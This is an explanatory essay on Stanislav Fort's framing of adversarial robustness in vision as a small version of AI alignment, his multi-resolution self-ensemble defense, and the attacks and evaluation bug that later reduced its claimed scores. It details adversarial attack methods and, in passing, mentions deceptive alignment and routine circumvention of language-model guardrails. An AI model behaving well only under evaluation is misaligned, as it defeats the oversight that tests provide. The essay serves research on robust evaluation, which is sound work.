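# Stanislav Fort's case for adversarial robustness in vision as a "baby version" of AI alignment

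## The argument of August 2024

Stanislav Fort is a machine learning researcher whose own page lists research positions at Google Brain, Anthropic, Stability AI and Google DeepMind. The bibliography site ML Anthology lists his papers on how neural networks learn, how they handle inputs unlike their training data, and attacks against language models. On 29 August 2024, he posted the essay *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment* on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites for AI safety.

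AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values and intentions. Fort claimed that a much smaller problem has the same structure. Image classifiers, the programs that put a label such as "cat" on a picture, fail badly on pictures with small, deliberate alterations. He argued that anyone who wants to align general AI should start by fixing that. The essay accompanied *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), a paper in which he and Balaji Lakshminarayanan of Google DeepMind proposed a new defense against such alterations. Fort has kept to the idea since. In 2026, when he was at the San Francisco company Aisle, he and two Stanford physicists called such images "a prototypical warmup problem of misalignment at the level of perception" (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, 2026).

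### Adversarial examples and how researchers measure them

Most of the work on this problem uses two collections of color photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, and CIFAR-100 has a hundred. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so it is stored as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it gets right.

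An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and deliberately so that a model misclassifies it while people still see the original class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described such examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They found such a change for every image they tried, in every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals.

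The search uses the same calculus that trains the network. During training, a program computes how the model's error would change if each internal weight moved slightly. Continuing that computation back to the pixels gives the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each of the 3,072 pixel values would increase the error. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) turned this into a one-line formula that moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.

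change = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and J the error. On one large photograph, an ε equal to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time.

To compare defenses, researchers have to agree on how much an attacker may change an image. The usual perturbation bound for CIFAR images is L∞ = 8/255, so an attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 3% of the range. The attacker may change all 3,072 values at once.

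The standard attack within this bound is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats the one-line recipe in smaller steps:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the bound.
2. Compute the gradient of the error with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move every value a little in the direction that raises the error.
4. Clip any value that has strayed more than 8 steps from the original, and return to step 2.

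PGD is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker can see the model's weights and compute its gradients. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after an attack, and it depends heavily on which attack is used. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) report a CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the single-step recipe, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. A reported robust accuracy is therefore only an upper limit, since a better attack could lower it.

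That network had been through adversarial training, the main defense then and now. Mądry and colleagues write it as two nested problems:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part uses PGD to search for the allowed change δ that most increases the model's error. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the error stays low even in this worst case. In practice, the training program attacks each batch of images and trains the model on the altered images with their correct labels. This kind of robustness lowers accuracy on clean images, where the same architecture reached 95.2% with ordinary training.

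Plain PGD can also make a defense look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this to its fixed step size and to the usual error measure, whose gradient shrinks to zero when a model is very sure of the right answer. The attack then has no direction to follow, although adversarial examples may be close by. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different error measures, a third looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth ignores gradients and only queries the model. Each runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to change the label of. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models, and AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had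 reported for all but two. They offered it as a minimum test that any new defense should pass.

*RobustBench* (2020), by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, introduced a leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The leaderboard excludes some designs, including classifiers that use randomness, because such features often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. Outsiders can also submit adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defense.

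Fort and Lakshminarayanan list the best mid-2024 scores at 8/255 as 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. Both came from adversarial training on large numbers of artificially generated images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) set the CIFAR-10 record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using 300 million distinct synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 itself. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) set the CIFAR-100 record in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. The top scores have risen little since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists them as 75.28% and 44.78%, while the best ordinary classifiers reach clean accuracies of 99.5% and 96.08%.

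Even a perfect model would probably fall short of 100%, because some attacks within the bound change what the picture shows or leave nothing recognizable in it. Three members of Bartoldson's team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their record model had misclassified. If they are credited with all the images the model got right, their average accuracy is about 90%. Three people from the research team are a small sample, but the figure agrees with the ceiling that the team's scaling laws predicted for ever larger training runs.

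### The analogy, premise by premise

Fort begins with computer vision. A person can look at a photograph and say "tortoise" at once, but nobody can write down the rule that leads from the light on the retina to the word. Fort calls this rule an implicit function, locked inside the skull. Engineers cannot copy it directly, so they collect labeled pictures and adjust a network until its answers match the labels. Fort sees alignment the same way. People hold values and preferences that they cannot fully state, and developers try to get them into a machine by similarly crude means, with no mathematical guarantee that the machine has learned what they intended.

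Fort is impressed that the method works extremely well on average. A brain and an artificial network differ in their structure and in how they learn. The brain also learns from a stream of video from two moving eyes, while the network learns from labeled still images. Yet they agree on the training images, on new images of the same kinds, and on images with a lot of random noise. More data, more computation and bigger networks have improved nearly every measure. These trends alone might suggest that scaling will solve the remaining problems.

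Fort's next premise is that spaces with very many dimensions allow failures that are both extremely rare and extremely numerous. A small calculation, based on Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, shows how both can be true.

In a toy example, a classifier adds up the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR image, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and the correct class leads by 4,220 points. If every number is then moved exactly 8 steps up or down, each change either reduces the lead by 8 or increases it by 8. When coin flips decide the directions, the changes nearly cancel. Wiping out the lead requires at least 1,800 of the 3,072 changes to reduce it, and the chance of that is less than one in 10²¹. A tester who tried a million random patterns every second would wait tens of millions of years, on average, for a single failure.

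But there are 2³⁰⁷² possible patterns, or about 10⁹²⁴, so even this tiny fraction amounts to more than 10⁹⁰⁰ patterns that break the classifier. An attacker with the gradient doesn't need luck to find one, because the gradient shows which way to change each number. When every change is in the right direction, two steps per number are enough.

Real networks are more complicated than this, but experiments show the same difference between random changes and changes found by search. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and still measured 51% accuracy. Adversarial changes less than a tenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Fort gives the example of a picture that a model labels a tortoise with 80% confidence and, after an invisible change, a tank with 99.999% confidence. He adds that when a picture of a cat is altered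 so that one network labels it a car, a quite different network will often label it a car too, while people still see a cat. Fort takes this as evidence that the networks share a way of seeing that differs from people's.

Fort concludes that a model can do very well on a fixed test set, which samples typical cases, while having failures of this kind next to almost every one of those cases. He calls such tests static evaluations. Finding the failures takes what he calls a dynamic evaluation, in which someone actively searches for them, much as red teams try to break a system before its release. He expects general AI systems to have similar hidden points of failure that are just as hard to deal with.

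Fort's last premise is that adversarial training cannot fix so many possible failures one by one, least of all with larger images and more classes. He describes the method as patching by hand, where someone finds a bad input, adds it to the training set with the right label, retrains the model and repeats the process. Mądry and colleagues had hoped for more from adversarial training, because a model with low error on the worst allowed change would be safe from every allowed change. The scores available in 2024 gave Fort some support. With one method, Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and only 42.67% on CIFAR-100, though the harder dataset lowers clean accuracy too. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching people on CIFAR-10 by scaling up existing methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, very roughly a billion times what their record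 model had used.

Fort sees the same habit in the safety training of language models, where developers add guardrails against known misuse and users routinely find ways around them. He considers this worse than the situation in vision, where the best image classifiers at least keep some of their accuracy against an attacker who can see everything inside them.

### The bolder claims

Much of this could be true of any two hard problems in machine learning, but Fort also makes a stronger claim, that the vision problem "simply has to be solved along the way to AI alignment". He reasons that it has the same form as alignment but is far more constrained and has established benchmarks, so researchers can test ideas there before relying on them for something larger. He quotes the attack researcher Nicholas Carlini on how little a decade of work had achieved, and treats the lack of progress as a bad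 sign for alignment as a whole.

He also connects the weakness of static tests to deceptive alignment, the worry that an AI system might behave well under evaluation while pursuing other aims. Fort says that an image classifier that passes its tests and then fails when it matters is "in a way" an analogue. He makes the comparison in one sentence and does not develop it.

Fort also believes that no small change to a picture of a cat could make a person see a rocket. The one known exception he allows is that adversarial images have some effect on people who see them for only 40 to 60 milliseconds. He disagrees with those who argue that human vision only looks safe because nobody can compute gradients through a brain, and that an attacker who could do so would find images that fool us too. He thinks that such images do not exist in general, and that human vision does something "fundamentally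 different and better" which engineers could copy.

That belief shaped the defense he offered with Lakshminarayanan, which borrows from the small, constant movements of the eye. It was also part of why he thought researchers could make some progress on the problem "relatively quickly". He presented the paper, which claimed record-level robustness with a hundredth to a thousandth of the usual compute, as a start.

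## The defense and its claimed results

Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from ResNet152, an ordinary network already trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large image collection. They changed what they fed into the network and how they got a prediction from it. The basic version did not use adversarial training, though nearly all the top models on the leaderboard relied on it.

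### Several copies of one image

A CIFAR picture normally enters a network as three channels, which are grids of numbers for red, green and blue. The defense replaces this with a multi-resolution input, a stack of noisy copies of the picture at different resolutions that the network classifies together. One copy keeps the full 32 pixels per side. The defense shrinks the other three to 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side and then enlarges them back to full size, which blurs them. Each of the four copies has three channels, so the network receives 12 channels in total.

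Each copy also gets its own random changes. The program adds noise at the low resolution and again at full resolution, shifts the copy by up to 3 pixels, and slightly alters its contrast and color. An attacker can only change the original picture, so the attack has to work at several degrees of blur and despite random changes that differ every time the model runs. A fine checkerboard of brighter and darker pixels, for example, mostly averages out in the 4-pixel copy.

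The idea came from microsaccades, the tiny involuntary movements of the eye. Even the smallest of them shifts the image by about 2 arcminutes, and the center of the eye can resolve about 1, so the image always moves by at least one "pixel". The standard explanation is that these movements keep the picture from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest that they also make vision more robust, because the brain judges a stream of slightly different images. Larger eye movements add variety in blur and color, since sharpness and color vision both weaken away from the center. They speculate that adversarial images have some effect on people who see them only for an instant because the brain then has just a few frames to work with. Their experiments tested only networks, so this account of human vision remains a hypothesis.

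To use the new input, they replaced the network's first layer with one that accepts 12 channels and its last layer with one for 10 or 100 classes. They then trained the whole network for a few epochs, or passes through the training images. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was essential, and about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ worked best. Higher rates could produce networks that did well on clean images but poorly under attack, so clean accuracy was a poor guide to robustness even among networks of the same design. Robust accuracy also peaked early in training and then declined.

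### Predictions from the middle of the network

The second part of the defense is based on an experiment that examined where in a network an attack takes effect. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took a ResNet152 adapted to CIFAR-10, froze its weights, and trained a linear probe at each of 54 layers. Each probe is a single layer of weights that makes a prediction from the network's internal activity at that layer. On clean images, the probes' accuracy increased with depth.

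Fort and Lakshminarayanan then attacked 128 images in the usual way, so that the network's final output was wrong. Probe accuracy collapsed at the last few layers but fell little at earlier ones. The probability of the attacker's chosen class rose only at the end of the network. For example, if the network labeled an altered picture of a dog as a car, most of the probes still classified it as a dog.

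They also aimed attacks at individual layers, including the first, the last and several in between. Each attack reduced accuracy at its target layer to zero, and most of the other damage was in nearby layers. Attacks on the early, middle or late layers left the other two groups largely intact. A separate workshop paper, *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, presents these results as evidence that networks have more robust internal representations than researchers had thought.

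The defense uses this pattern in a self-ensemble, a classifier that combines the predictions read off several layers of one network. An attacker has to fool many layers with the same change. In a test on CIFAR-10 without multi-resolution inputs, a self-ensemble kept some accuracy at a bound of 5/255, while the final layer alone lost all accuracy at around 3/255. But the probe experiments don't measure how hard it is to fool all the layers together, because each of those attacks targeted only one layer.

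### CrossMax

A self-ensemble usually combines its members' predictions by averaging their logits, the raw scores that a classifier gives each class before converting them into probabilities. But if an attacker makes one member extremely confident in the wrong class, that member can outweigh all the others.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan took their alternative from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Exaggerating a bid doesn't lower the price. Their rule, CrossMax, similarly ignores the most enthusiastic predictor for each class:

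1. Subtract each predictor's highest logit from all of its logits, so that its favorite class scores 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any predictor now gives it.
3. For each class, take the median of the predictors' scores, or the k-th highest, and choose the class with the highest result.

The first step removes an arbitrary offset from each predictor's logits. Adding 100 to all of a predictor's logits would leave its probabilities unchanged but could give it far more weight in a comparison with other predictors. The second step, which the authors call less intuitive, is meant to make a class win through consistent support across predictors. They use the median to combine separate networks of equal quality. For the layers of one network, they use the third-highest score because early layers are less accurate than late ones.

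Suppose three predictors score a picture of a dog, and an attacker has fooled the third:

| Predictor | Logits for (dog, cat, car) | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (4, 2, 0) | (0, −2, −4) | (0, −1, −4) |
| Second | (3, 2, 1) | (0, −1, −2) | (0, 0, −2) |
| Third, fooled | (1, 0, 12) | (−11, −12, 0) | (−11, −11, 0) |

The mean of the original logits is about (2.7, 1.3, 4.3), so averaging picks car. CrossMax takes each class's median in the last column, which gives (0, −1, −2), so it picks dog.

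A plain median of the original logits would also pick dog here, giving (3, 2, 1), so the case for the two subtractions rests on an experiment with ten small networks, trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked together at a bound of 4/255. The median alone kept 4% accuracy. Adding only the first subtraction also gave 4%, and adding only the second gave 0%. Applying both in the order above gave 22%, and reversing the order gave 0%. The paper offers no theory of why the order matters.

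A second test addressed gradient masking, where a defense gives misleading or useless gradients, so that gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. On a CIFAR-100 self-ensemble with some adversarial training, the full CrossMax rule kept 57.8% accuracy, which fell to 39.1% when a mean replaced its last step. The authors reasoned that accuracy would have fallen much further if the last step had been hiding the gradients, and concluded that masking was very unlikely. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) later showed that CrossMax does mask gradients.

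### The scores and what they count

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported scores of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. With it, they reported about 78% and 51%, compared with leaderboard records of 73.71% and 42.67%. They also presented the work at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop.

These figures come from the strongest version of the defense, which applies CrossMax twice, first to combine the layers within each network and then to combine three separately trained networks. The adversarial training was light, with a few epochs of the single-step attack. All the tests used the version of AutoAttack for randomized models, which runs two forms of PGD in sequence and averages gradients over repeated random draws.

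| Robust accuracy at 8/255 (%) | CIFAR-10, headline | CIFAR-10, after both attacks | CIFAR-100, headline | CIFAR-100, after both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-resolution input only | 41.44 | 21.88 | 25.00 | 13.28 |
| With self-ensemble | 53.12 | 43.75 | 46.29 | 30.08 |
| Three self-ensembles | 71.88 | 68.75 | 48.16 | 37.32 |
| Three self-ensembles, adversarial training | 78.13 | 72.65 | 51.28 | 43.04 |

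On CIFAR-10, the multi-resolution input accounts for about 41 points of the headline score, the self-ensemble for about 12, and combining three networks for about 19. On CIFAR-100, the extra networks add less than two points, and the multi-resolution input and self-ensemble account for the rest.

The CIFAR-10 scores come from only 128 test images. A score of 71.88% means 92 correct answers, with a standard error of about 4 points, so the claimed lead of 4.4 points with adversarial training is barely larger than the standard error. The main CIFAR-100 results used 512 images, and the paper reports error margins of 2 to 3 points for them. The CIFAR-100 leads of 5.5 and 8.6 points therefore look more reliable.

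The headline scores are also higher than the scores after both attacks, even though robust accuracy should be whatever remains at the end. The model's randomness probably explains the difference. AutoAttack keeps a running count, as sample output from RobustBench shows, and removes an image once the model misclassifies it. But Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe adversarial accuracy as the accuracy when the attacked images are fed back to the network. The model draws new noise on this second try and classifies some of the removed images correctly.

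The running count can lower a random model's score through bad luck, while the second try gives the model another chance. But the running count seems closer to what matters for security, because an attacker who can submit an image repeatedly needs only one failure. By that count, most of the defense's lead over earlier records disappears. Without adversarial training, it scores 37.32% on CIFAR-100, below the leaderboard's 42.67%. With adversarial training, it falls slightly short of the CIFAR-10 record and beats the CIFAR-100 record by 0.4 points, well within the margin of error.

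Zhang and colleagues trained models with the public code and measured 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. Their own attacks then reduced both scores much further. The public code didn't include the larger models and adversarial training behind the best scores, so they couldn't check those scores directly.

The paper contains no calculation to support Fort's claim that the defense needed 100 to 1,000 times less compute than its rivals. The closest support is the short training. The text describes 13 epochs on 50,000 images, or 650,000 image passes per network, though a table caption says 20 epochs. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their record CIFAR-10 model on 300 million synthetic images and also had to attack those images during training. Counting images easily gives a ratio in the hundreds. But that count leaves out the original training on ImageNet. It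 also doesn't account for the defense enlarging each image to 224 by 224 pixels, 49 times as many as before, or for the best version needing three networks.

The ImageNet training also qualifies the claim that the defense uses no extra data. To show that the method didn't depend on this training, the authors trained a smaller network from scratch on CIFAR-10 alone. Its headline score was 64.06% on 1,024 images, but this fell to 44.53% after both attacks.

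### Attacks that look like their targets

In addition to benchmark scores, the paper proposes the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, which holds that a model will resist attacks if the attacks on it usually make sense to a human viewer. Attacks on an ordinary classifier usually look like noise. But if the only way to make a model label an image "apple" is to draw something like an apple, the model's concept of an apple should be close to a person's.

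To test their model, Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a plain gray image and took 400 gradient steps toward a class. This produced recognizable pictures, and they printed four for each of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes to show that they had not picked the best ones. The same procedure produced noise on an ordinary ResNet152 and suggestive patterns that fell short of real images on the record CIFAR-100 model of Wang and colleagues. Both of those networks also classified the new model's apple as an apple, while the images generated from each of them were classified as the intended class only by the network they came from.

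Attacks that began with real photographs made similar changes. One added an edge down the middle of a pear so that it became two apples, and another turned a white cloud into snow on a mountain. These attacks could make changes of up to 128/255, 16 times the usual bound of 8/255, which is enough to redraw the picture. The sensible way they redrew it is some evidence about what the model has learned, but a different, noise-like change within 8/255 could still fool the model.

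An earlier defense, ME-Net, should also have prompted some caution. Zhang and colleagues point out that attacks on ME-Net looked meaningful too, but it had little robustness against attacks designed for it. Many robust models do have interpretable gradients, but the hypothesis also requires that models with interpretable gradients be robust, and ME-Net is a counterexample.

The authors also turned the multi-resolution idea around to make pictures with networks that nobody had trained to draw. An ordinary attack adjusts one grid of pixels. They wrote the change as a sum of grids at every resolution and adjusted all of them at once:

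change = P₁ + P₂ + … + P₂₂₄

P₁ is a single block of color stretched over the whole image, P₂ is a 2 by 2 grid stretched the same way, and P₂₂₄ is the full-resolution grid. In practice the search spreads the change over all the scales, although it could put the whole change into P₂₂₄ and produce the usual noise.

The method worked with ordinary ImageNet classifiers and with CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. For a text about the University of Cambridge, changing only the full-resolution pixels produced noise. Adding random noise during the search produced a hint of structure, and random shifts brought out the shapes of buildings. Adding all the resolutions made the picture clear. Images altered by this method also misled several commercial vision-language models.

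In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) developed the idea into a general method for generating and editing images. They used three versions of CLIP and 100 optimization steps, which took seconds on one graphics processor. The method can change a photograph's style or add snow to a landscape. It can also rebuild a picture's main content from CLIP's summary of it, which compresses 150,528 pixel values into 512 numbers. Some versions of CLIP worked badly for no obvious reason.

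Fort and Whitaker argue that adversarial examples may result more from searches that ignore the structure of natural images than from a basic flaw in the networks. This explains well why their pictures look natural, and Zhang and colleagues also credit the multi-resolution idea with uses in visualization and image generation. The argument helps less with security, because small pixel changes can still fool the ordinary CLIP models used in these experiments, and an attacker has no reason to choose the search that makes more natural-looking pictures.

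## The attack, the bug and the corrected result

Christian Schlarmann, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein were the first to publicly challenge the paper, in a comment on OpenReview, the site where it was under review for a conference. Croce and Hein had built AutoAttack, the tool that produced the paper's headline scores.

On 22 November 2024, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr followed with a short report, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. Carlini is the attack researcher whose pessimistic assessment of the field Fort had quoted in his essay. Using the public code, the four reduced the defense's accuracy at 8/255 from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100.

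They did this with an adaptive attack, one built specifically for this defense. An attacker who has read the paper can work out which component is blocking AutoAttack's fixed procedure and bypass it. For example, an earlier defense, k-winners-take-all, kept 19% accuracy under AutoAttack but 0% under an attack built for it.

The figures of 4% and 1% later turned out to be too low because of a bug that affected only the last part of the attack. But most of the drop in accuracy came earlier, from techniques for getting around gradient masking.

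### Why the gradients were misleading

PGD works only when the gradient shows reasonably well how the model's output changes near the input, and gradient masking makes the gradient unreliable. Zhang and colleagues traced the masking to the defense's randomness and its way of combining predictions.

The randomness is the easier of the two to deal with. The model makes new random changes on every run, so the same picture gives a different gradient each time. Part of each gradient comes from those random changes rather than from the picture and the network. The usual remedy, called expectation over transformation, is for the attacker to compute the gradient over many runs and step in the average direction. If the random changes are independent between runs, the random part of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so 20 runs reduce it by a factor of about 4.5.

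Averaging doesn't solve the problem with CrossMax, which can mislead an attacker even when nothing is random. For each class it takes a median or a third-highest score, so only a few predictors affect the result at any moment. In the earlier example of three predictors looking at a dog, the final score of −2 for "car" came from the second predictor, which rated car two points below dog. Small changes to the first or third predictor's logits would leave the score at −2, so its gradient with respect to those logits is zero. If the first predictor's score for car overtook the second's, the gradient would switch abruptly from the second predictor to the first.

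Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted this switching. They called it a "cat-and-mouse-like setup for the attacker", because the predictor in the deciding position changes as the attacker targets it. The switching hinders an attacker who follows CrossMax's own gradients, but an attacker doesn't have to use those gradients.

The alternative is a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the altered images on a model that is easier to attack and then tries them on the real one. Keller Jordan demonstrated this in *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, where he trained ten networks and combined them in two ways, with CrossMax and as a standard ensemble.

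| Accuracy on the attacked images (%) | CrossMax ensemble | Standard ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| PGD computed against CrossMax | 77.8 | 78.4 |
| PGD computed against the standard ensemble | 2.2 | 2.4 |

The images computed against CrossMax were poor attacks on either ensemble. Those computed against the standard ensemble broke both almost completely, so CrossMax was just as vulnerable as the standard one. The whole run, including training, took about a minute. Jordan notes that the original paper reported a much lower accuracy, about 17%, for its own ten-network ensemble, and suggests that the paper's stronger attack partly overcame the masking. The test covers only CrossMax, not the multi-resolution input.

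It also shows what was missing from Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own check for masking. They compared the full rule with a version that averaged in its last step, but they attacked each version only through its own gradients. Testing the original on images that fool the averaged version is more informative.

Zhang and colleagues also plotted the defense's loss surface, which shows the model's error as a height that changes with the picture. An attack can climb a smooth surface steadily by following the slope. This surface was rough, so the slope at any one point was a poor guide to where the error was high.

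Further evidence came from an attack unit test, which checks the attack rather than the defense. The tester slightly modifies the network so that every image has an adversarial example within the bound. A sound attack should then find one every time, but the attack used on this defense did so in only 60% of cases. This figure can't be turned into a corrected accuracy, because the test uses a modified network. It does mean that an image's survival under such an attack is weak evidence that the image is safe. The problem is common. In an earlier trial, the original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defenses failed this kind of test.

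Masked gradients can be bad at finding the small changes that the benchmark allows and still be informative over longer distances. This plausibly explains how Fort and Lakshminarayanan had drawn recognizable apples and mountains by following their model's gradients. Those searches took 400 steps, so much of the randomness would have averaged out. They could also make changes far larger than 8/255, which let them follow the broad shape of the surface despite its bumps. In addition, most of the pictures came from the multi-resolution network, apparently without CrossMax.

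### Taking the defense apart

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack left the released model with 61.8% accuracy. Plain PGD reduced accuracy to 54.0%, which was already a warning sign, because AutoAttack's gradient attacks are meant to improve on PGD. These attacks choose their step size partly by checking whether the error is still rising, which the defense's randomness may have made hard to judge.

The critics then made a copy of the model, replacing CrossMax with a simple mean to combine its layers. They computed the attack on the copy and tested the resulting images on the real defense. This one change lowered accuracy by more than 21 points, to 32.6%. Averaging the gradients over the model's randomness lowered it further, to 27.5%. On CIFAR-100, the same steps lowered the defense's accuracy from 47.9% under AutoAttack to 19.5%.

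The first report and the corrected one have identical numbers up to this point. The bug came later, when the critics ran the attack repeatedly to refine the altered images.

### How 8/255 became 160/255

Fort found the bug shortly before the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. He had written his own version of the attack, which strictly tracked how much each pixel changed, and couldn't consistently reproduce the reported results. He then looked through the critics' code in their private repository. Fort (2025) explains the bug in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*.

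Within each round, the code correctly clipped the change after every update to at most 8 steps from the image that the round had started with. The first round started with the original photograph, but each later round started with the altered image from the previous round and could add up to 8 more steps. Fort measured a largest change of about 15.8 steps after two rounds, 23.6 after three and 30.5 after four. With the default of 20 rounds, the total could reach 160.

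Under the 8/255 limit, a pixel with a value of 100 must stay between 92 and 108. After 20 rounds of the faulty attack, it could have any value from 0 to 255. One of the images in Fort's note had changed by up to 83 steps, and the damage is easy to see. A model's wrong answer on an image changed that much is not evidence about its robustness at 8/255.

Zhang agreed with the diagnosis by email on 10 December, and Tramèr acknowledged it publicly two days later: "This was an unfortunate mistake, sorry about that."

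Mistakes in evaluation code can just as easily make a defense look too strong. Seven months earlier, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) had described a defense accepted at a leading security conference whose evaluation contained a bug. Changing one line of code reduced the defense's accuracy to 0%. In Fort's case, the error was on the attackers' side and made the defense look too weak. Comparing each final image with the original and recording the largest difference in any pixel would have caught it.

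### What survived the correction

In February 2025 the two groups of critics published a corrected report together under a new title, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They admitted the error and kept every change within 8/255 of the original image. With further tuning, the attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 27.5% to 11.3%. The final accuracy was 10.9%, counting an image as broken if either of two attacks succeeded. The final figure for CIFAR-100 was about 14%.

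| Robust accuracy at 8/255 (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| After transfer and averaging over randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Final figure in the first report, with the bug | 4 | 1 |
| Final figure in the corrected report | 10.9 | 14 |

The attack stages that the bug did not affect account for about 34 of the 51 points lost on CIFAR-10 and about 28 of the 34 lost on CIFAR-100. Those stages alone cut the defense's AutoAttack score by more than half on both datasets.

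Fort was right that the near-zero results were wrong, and the correction matters most on CIFAR-100, where the score rose from 1% to 14%. Oddly, the defense now scores higher on the harder dataset, whereas AutoAttack had found the opposite. The CIFAR-100 attack may have more room for improvement. The corrected scores on both datasets are upper limits.

Fort also objected to the critics' choice of model, a point the correction didn't settle. They had tested one from a public demonstration notebook, while the version he considered strong reads predictions from all 54 layers of the ResNet152. In his January note, Fort reported that this version kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under his own adaptive attack, with changes to the image limited to 8/255. He also argued that some of the successful attacks had altered what people see in the picture.

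Fort's 20% is a preliminary figure. The note doesn't give the number of test images or the details of the attack, and Fort was testing his own defense, which makes it harder to know whether he made the attack as strong as possible. Still, it would not be surprising if a stronger version did somewhat better than 14%. More importantly, if the true number is close to 20%, it is less than half of both the 46% that the paper had claimed for a single self-ensemble on CIFAR-100 and the leaderboard record of 42.67%.

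As for the conference submission, ML Anthology lists Fort's publications up to 2026 and includes only the workshop version of the paper.

### The same failure in another defense

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) had already shown in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* how a model can get excellent AutoAttack scores with almost no robustness. They froze ordinary trained classifiers, put a small image-cleaning network in front, and trained only that network, for at most one pass through the data and at a very low learning rate.

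A small ResNet treated this way on CIFAR-10 had 91% accuracy on clean images and kept 88% under 50 steps of PGD, but it had no real robustness. The front end barely changes the picture, so Boytsov and colleagues could leave it out when computing gradients, and this attack fooled the model on every image. Square, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 1%.

They then trained three such models and had the program pick one at random for each prediction. Accuracy was now 74% under Square and 3% under the attack that bypassed the front ends. The randomness had disabled Square, the only component of AutoAttack that worked despite the masking. On CIFAR-100, their best random ensemble scored 54% under AutoAttack, well above the leaderboard's best of 42.7%, but only 3% under the adaptive attack.

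Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their defense with the randomized version of AutoAttack, which they described as the hardest test available. It contains only gradient attacks, averaged over 20 draws, so it can miss weaknesses in a model that is random and also masks its gradients. RobustBench doesn't accept randomized models, so the paper's claim to third place on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard was not a ranking under the leaderboard's rules.

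Boytsov and colleagues produced masking with a very low learning rate and very short training, much the same conditions in which Fort and Lakshminarayanan's networks had looked most robust. The two designs differ, so this doesn't establish a common cause, but it is a reason to suspect that some of that apparent robustness was masking.

### The strongest models remain untested

The paper's best scores came from the combinations of three self-ensembles and from all the versions with adversarial training. The critics never had access to these models, and no one has published an adaptive test of them.

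Combining three networks with CrossMax adds another layer of the same sorting, so the headline scores of 72% and 48% without adversarial training deserve little trust. Adversarial training is different, because it is known to produce some real robustness. Boytsov and colleagues tried their front ends on classifiers with three strengths of adversarial training, from attacks of 2/255 up to the full 8/255, again in random ensembles:

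| Bound used in adversarial training | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Accuracy under the adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.8 | 18.2 |
| 4/255 | 89.0 | 35.6 |
| 8/255 | 80.2 | 45.2 |

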